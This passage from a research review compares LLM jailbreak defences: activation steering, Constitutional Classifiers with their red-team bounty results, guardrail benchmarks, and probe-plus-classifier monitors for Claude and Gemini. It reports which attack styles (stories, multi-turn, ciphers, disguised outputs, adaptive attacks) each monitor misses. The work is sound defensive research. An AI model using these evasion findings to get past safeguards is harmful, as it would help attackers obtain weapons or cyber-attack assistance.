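### Does stopping a jailbreak explain it?

The earlier doubt that subtracting jailbreak vectors might cause refusal in general applies even more strongly to steering with a fixed refusal direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, this steering stopped every attack that Sheng and colleagues tried, but it also stopped 96% of answers to harmless questions. It would presumably have had the same effect regardless of what the jailbreaks had changed inside the model.

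Selective steering provides better evidence, but for a different claim, that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produce different hidden states. AlphaSteer relies on this difference to stop jailbreaks while sparing harmless prompts, and its results show that the difference exists. They don't show that jailbreaks work by moving hidden states, because a developer could get the same pattern of behaviour without steering, by attaching an accurate text classifier to a fixed refusal message.

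AdaSteer claims more specifically that prompts further from refusal need stronger steering. The static geometric account predicts this, and Zhao and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship. Position along the refusal direction is a weaker predictor of which attacks succeed. On Llama, a persona prompt and a cipher attack had almost the same average position (both about −72), but the model resisted the persona prompt 57% of the time and never resisted the cipher attack. This comparison is rough because the averages cover only prompts that the model answered, but it suggests that something besides position also affects whether an attack succeeds.

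Circuit-breaker training used harmful answers but no attacks, yet it protected against many kinds of attack. This suggests that different jailbreaks lead to similar internal states once the model starts to write a harmful answer, which supports a different part of the geometric account. The semantic account also predicts this similarity, as well as the drift that TrajGuard measures.

Another problem is that steering may reach states that no prompt can. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, who worked on the *Science* paper, told MIT News that its method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't. If so, steering might control refusal through an internal path that jailbreaks never use.

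The tests of AlphaSteer and AdaSteer also lack harmless prompts written in the style of the attacks. Their harmless examples are mostly direct questions, everyday instructions and mathematics problems, while many of the attacks are long and oddly written, so either method may partly be detecting style. The test suggested earlier for jailbreak vectors, which puts harmless requests inside the same stories and personas, would also work here. If AlphaSteer's push stayed large on these prompts, the method would be responding to the style, and people who use chatbots for fiction and role-play would get many of the mistaken refusals. If the push shrank, the hidden state would still carry information about the harm inside an attack's story, even though the undefended model answers the request.

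## How internal monitors compare with text classifiers and written rules

Developers can also stop jailbreaks by adding a monitor that blocks harmful requests and answers, which leaves the model's hidden states unchanged. The monitor can be a text classifier, which uses the words of the conversation, or an internal monitor, usually a probe, which uses the hidden states that the model computes while processing those words. Anthropic and Google have both tested monitors on their commercial models, so some of the evidence comes from much larger models than those in most steering experiments.

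The standards that apply to steering defences apply to monitors too, along with what they cost to run.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

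The system applies these rules indirectly, through two classifiers trained on example conversations. A language model without safety training uses the rules to write harmful and harmless examples, and the researchers add translations, paraphrases and versions in known jailbreak formats. One classifier checks the user's message. The other follows the answer as the protected model writes it and estimates at each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway through.

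This design addresses both failures that Wei and colleagues described. The translations and jailbreak formats broaden the training data, and the classifiers generally caught more attacks as the number of these variations grew. A classifier's only task is to judge harm, so a prompt can't easily exploit a conflict between safety and helpfulness.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 took part actively. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous subject. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get the model to answer ten questions. They submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. However, this version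 refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product.

An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. These figures are much better, but nobody had spent thousands of hours trying to break this version. When the researchers applied the same methods to the early version's wider set of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

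The researchers also ran a sample of the participants' prompts through several versions of the system. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The rate without safety training was probably low because participants had reworded the questions so heavily that even an unrestricted model often gave answers that didn't count as successes. Participants had also written their prompts to get past the classifiers, so the sample doesn't show how well safety training works against attacks in general.

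Partial protection may still be valuable, because making a weapon takes many steps. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of success at each of ten independent steps, the chance of succeeding at all ten would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Real steps are unlikely to be independent, though, since a strategy that works on one question may well work on similar ones.

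### Models that reason about a written policy

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, trains the model itself to reason about a written safety policy before answering. In principle this should help with unfamiliar attacks, because the model can apply the policy to forms of request that weren't in its training examples.

Xu and colleagues list deliberative alignment, separate guardrails and training-data filtering among the methods behind o1-mini. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, past-tense requests often jailbroke this model even when it seemed to have detected the possible harm, so a model can take the harm into account and still wrongly comply. But this was one attack on an early reasoning model, so it is weak evidence about deliberative alignment as a whole.

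The two uses of written rules also differ in how much computation and retraining they require. Xu and colleagues point out that defences that retrain the model usually add little computation when it runs, but a developer has to repeat the training for every new model. A developer can attach a separate text classifier to several models and update it without retraining any of them.

### Guardrails tested on the same model

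Companies test their systems on different models, attacks and subjects, so we can't compare their results directly. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests several monitors on Llama-3-8B with nine kinds of attack. The table lists X-Teaming, the automated multi-turn attack described earlier, separately because it succeeded far more often than the others and dominates the overall average.

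| Guardrail | What it examines | Average success of the other eight attacks | Success of X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt and answer | 13% | 96% |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 4% | 96% |
| WildGuard | Prompt and answer | 6% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 4% | 92% |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt and answer | 4% | 95% |
| GradSafe | Model's gradients | 13% | 95% |
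| Gradient Cuff | Model's gradients | 9% | 64% |

The last two are internal monitors that use gradients rather than hidden-state probes. The gradients measure how small changes to the model's weights or to its internal representation of the prompt would affect its tendency to comply or refuse. The best text classifiers did better against the first eight attacks, but Gradient Cuff did better against X-Teaming. X-Teaming generates new prompts in response to each system, so the small differences between scores above 90% probably mean little.

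Despite its advantage, Gradient Cuff flagged 8.3% of everyday instructions, the highest rate of any guardrail in the study, and was one of the slowest. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests when it checked only the prompt. Checking the answer as well reduced this to less than 5%, but that check could not run until the model had written the answer.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* found a similar conflict between protection, usability and speed.

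 The 2026 benchmark covers six guardrails for AI systems that act in physical environments, such as robots, and none of them avoided the trade-off.

### A cheap probe in front of a text classifier

Anthropic's next system combines both kinds of monitor. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first looked for weaknesses in the earlier design. Some attackers had scattered a harmful request through a longer text, and others had got the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer couldn't recognise the harm. Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another.

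The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they put a smaller classifier in front of it and sent only suspicious conversations, about 10% of traffic, to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation and the smaller one uses a third of that, the average is about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of this because it reads every conversation.

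A probe avoids most of that remaining computation because it uses hidden states the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Their probe combines the hidden states from every layer at token $t$ into one long list, $\psi_t$, and gives each token a score. During training, it averages the scores over 16 tokens so that a single unusual token doesn't trigger it:

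$$z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad \bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Each training label applies to a whole conversation, so if an answer begins harmlessly and later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to flag the harmless beginning too. The researchers therefore weight each token's error in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the token's average score. A token with an average score of 3 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a score of −2, so the probe learns mainly from the tokens it scores highest for harm.

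In the final system, the probe monitors every conversation and sends those above a threshold to a text classifier. The system then combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks a conversation when the final score is above 0, and the probe gives a score of 1. If the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.8 and the conversation continues. If the classifier gives 2, the final score is 1.45 and the system blocks the conversation. The probe can therefore flag conversations fairly readily without causing many refusals.

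People again tried to break each system, this time with eight questions about weapons. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that got more than five questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
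| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe clearly saves a lot of compute, but the evidence that it made the system harder to break is much weaker. Researchers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with about two expected at the rate for the two text classifiers in sequence. The tests also used different protected models, questions and rewards. The probe system refused slightly more ordinary traffic than the two systems before it, though all the refusal rates are low.

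A test on about 7,000 recorded attack conversations gives better evidence that the probe is useful alongside a text classifier. The probe nearly matched the larger text classifier, and combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the larger classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. However, the attackers had not designed these prompts to defeat the probe, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

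### Where probes and text classifiers make different mistakes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed comparison in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes that use the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyber attacks, and compared them with language models prompted to classify the same requests. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

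A simple probe that averages its score over all the tokens failed badly on long prompts. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and ten consecutive harmful ones score 5 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, which looks harmless. The researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which here would be 5. But a long prompt has more windows in which a harmless passage could score highly by chance, so some designs of this type produced many false positives.

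| | Simple averaging probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Cybersecurity questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short, plain requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
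| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests hidden in new stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The preferred probe caught more known jailbreaks, which include nonsense suffixes, than the text classifier did, but it missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks and requests hidden in stories as the classifier did. This resembles the earlier finding that the harm signal usually survives a suffix attack but is often weak under persuasion. If a story changes what the model's hidden states represent, a monitor that reads them may miss the harm too, while a separate model prompted to look for attacks may detect it.

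That explanation is plausible but untested. The probe's training data included multi-turn attacks but no requests hidden in stories, which could explain its failures on stories. The text classifier also flagged more of the harmless cybersecurity questions, so part of its advantage may come from flagging more prompts in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, missed 33.9% of the stories, so access to the text didn't guarantee a good result.

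Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with a language model by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system treats a request as harmless if the score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. It runs the language model only when the score falls between them. Anthropic's system, by contrast, always runs the classifier before blocking a conversation.

When about 8% of requests went to Flash, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because real attacks are rare. The accuracy gain is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, but the cost reduction doesn't depend on that gain.

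Probes may also have an advantage with encoded text, because they can use the protected model's own decoding, while a separate filter has to decode the message itself. Kramár and colleagues cite work in which probes defended against ciphers better than language models did. Reusing the model's decoding could reduce the resources needed to keep a safeguard's abilities close to those of the model it protects.

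Adaptive attacks, in which an attacker optimises inputs against a monitor, can evade both internal monitors and text filters. Kramár and colleagues say their own methods do not significantly reduce the success of these attacks.

### How robust the guarded models are

Claude Sonnet 4.5, guarded by Anthropic's probe and classifier, has the strongest result here for a commercial model. In about 1,736 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak that made it answer all eight weapons questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. These defences would probably be a serious obstacle to an attacker without specialist skills.

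The result doesn't rule out that more capable attackers could find a universal jailbreak. The main test of the preceding system, which used two text classifiers, had also produced none, but experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. Unsuccessful attacks therefore give some idea of the effort a jailbreak requires, but they can't show that none exists.

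These safeguards also cover only certain subjects. Anthropic's tests concerned weapons and Google's concerned cyber attacks, so we can't infer much from either about requests for other material, such as the Holocaust-denial essays that Nogueira and colleagues obtained. For subjects without a dedicated monitor, protection depends more on the model's training. Ye and colleagues got past this training in GPT-5 models by imitating private reasoning. All these figures apply to particular versions of models and safeguards, so later versions may not be equally robust.

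### Whether a successful defence identifies the cause

A monitor can stop a jailbreak without detecting what made it work. For example, a classifier that recognises weapons instructions in an answer will block them whether the attacker used a story, a conflict between instructions or a nonsense suffix. The success of a probe therefore does not by itself support the geometric account, nor does the success of a text classifier by itself support the semantic or rule-based account.

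Anthropic's probe is especially hard to assign to one account because its training examples came from written rules and a text classifier supplied the labels. The probe learned to find in the hidden states a distinction that people had first defined by meaning. Its success therefore has the same limit as AlphaSteer's, and TrajGuard's reliance on a judge that reads the text raises a similar difficulty.

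The evidence from written rules doesn't show which account is correct either. Classifiers improved when their training covered more forms of attack, as the rule-based account predicts for safety training. But more varied examples improve most classifiers, and a probe trained on them may improve too. Adding classifiers to Claude had a large effect, which could mean that a separate monitor avoids the conflict between helpfulness and safety, or that Anthropic trained the classifiers more thoroughly on the relevant attacks.

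The probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. This could mean that hidden states contain information about the protected model's behaviour that the text doesn't, but it could also result from ordinary differences between the monitors. The probe applied a simple linear score to Claude Sonnet 4's hidden states, while the text classifier was a separately trained version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Two monitors this different would probably make different mistakes even if both detected only the meaning of the text.

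Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same conversations to a second model that isn't under attack and training an identical probe on its hidden states. If this probe improved the text classifier's results as much as the original did, the benefit would come from having another way to read the text. If the original probe helped more, even when the second model was equally capable, the answering model's hidden states would contain something specific to that model. Researchers would then have to change that part of the state to find out whether it helps cause the jailbreak.
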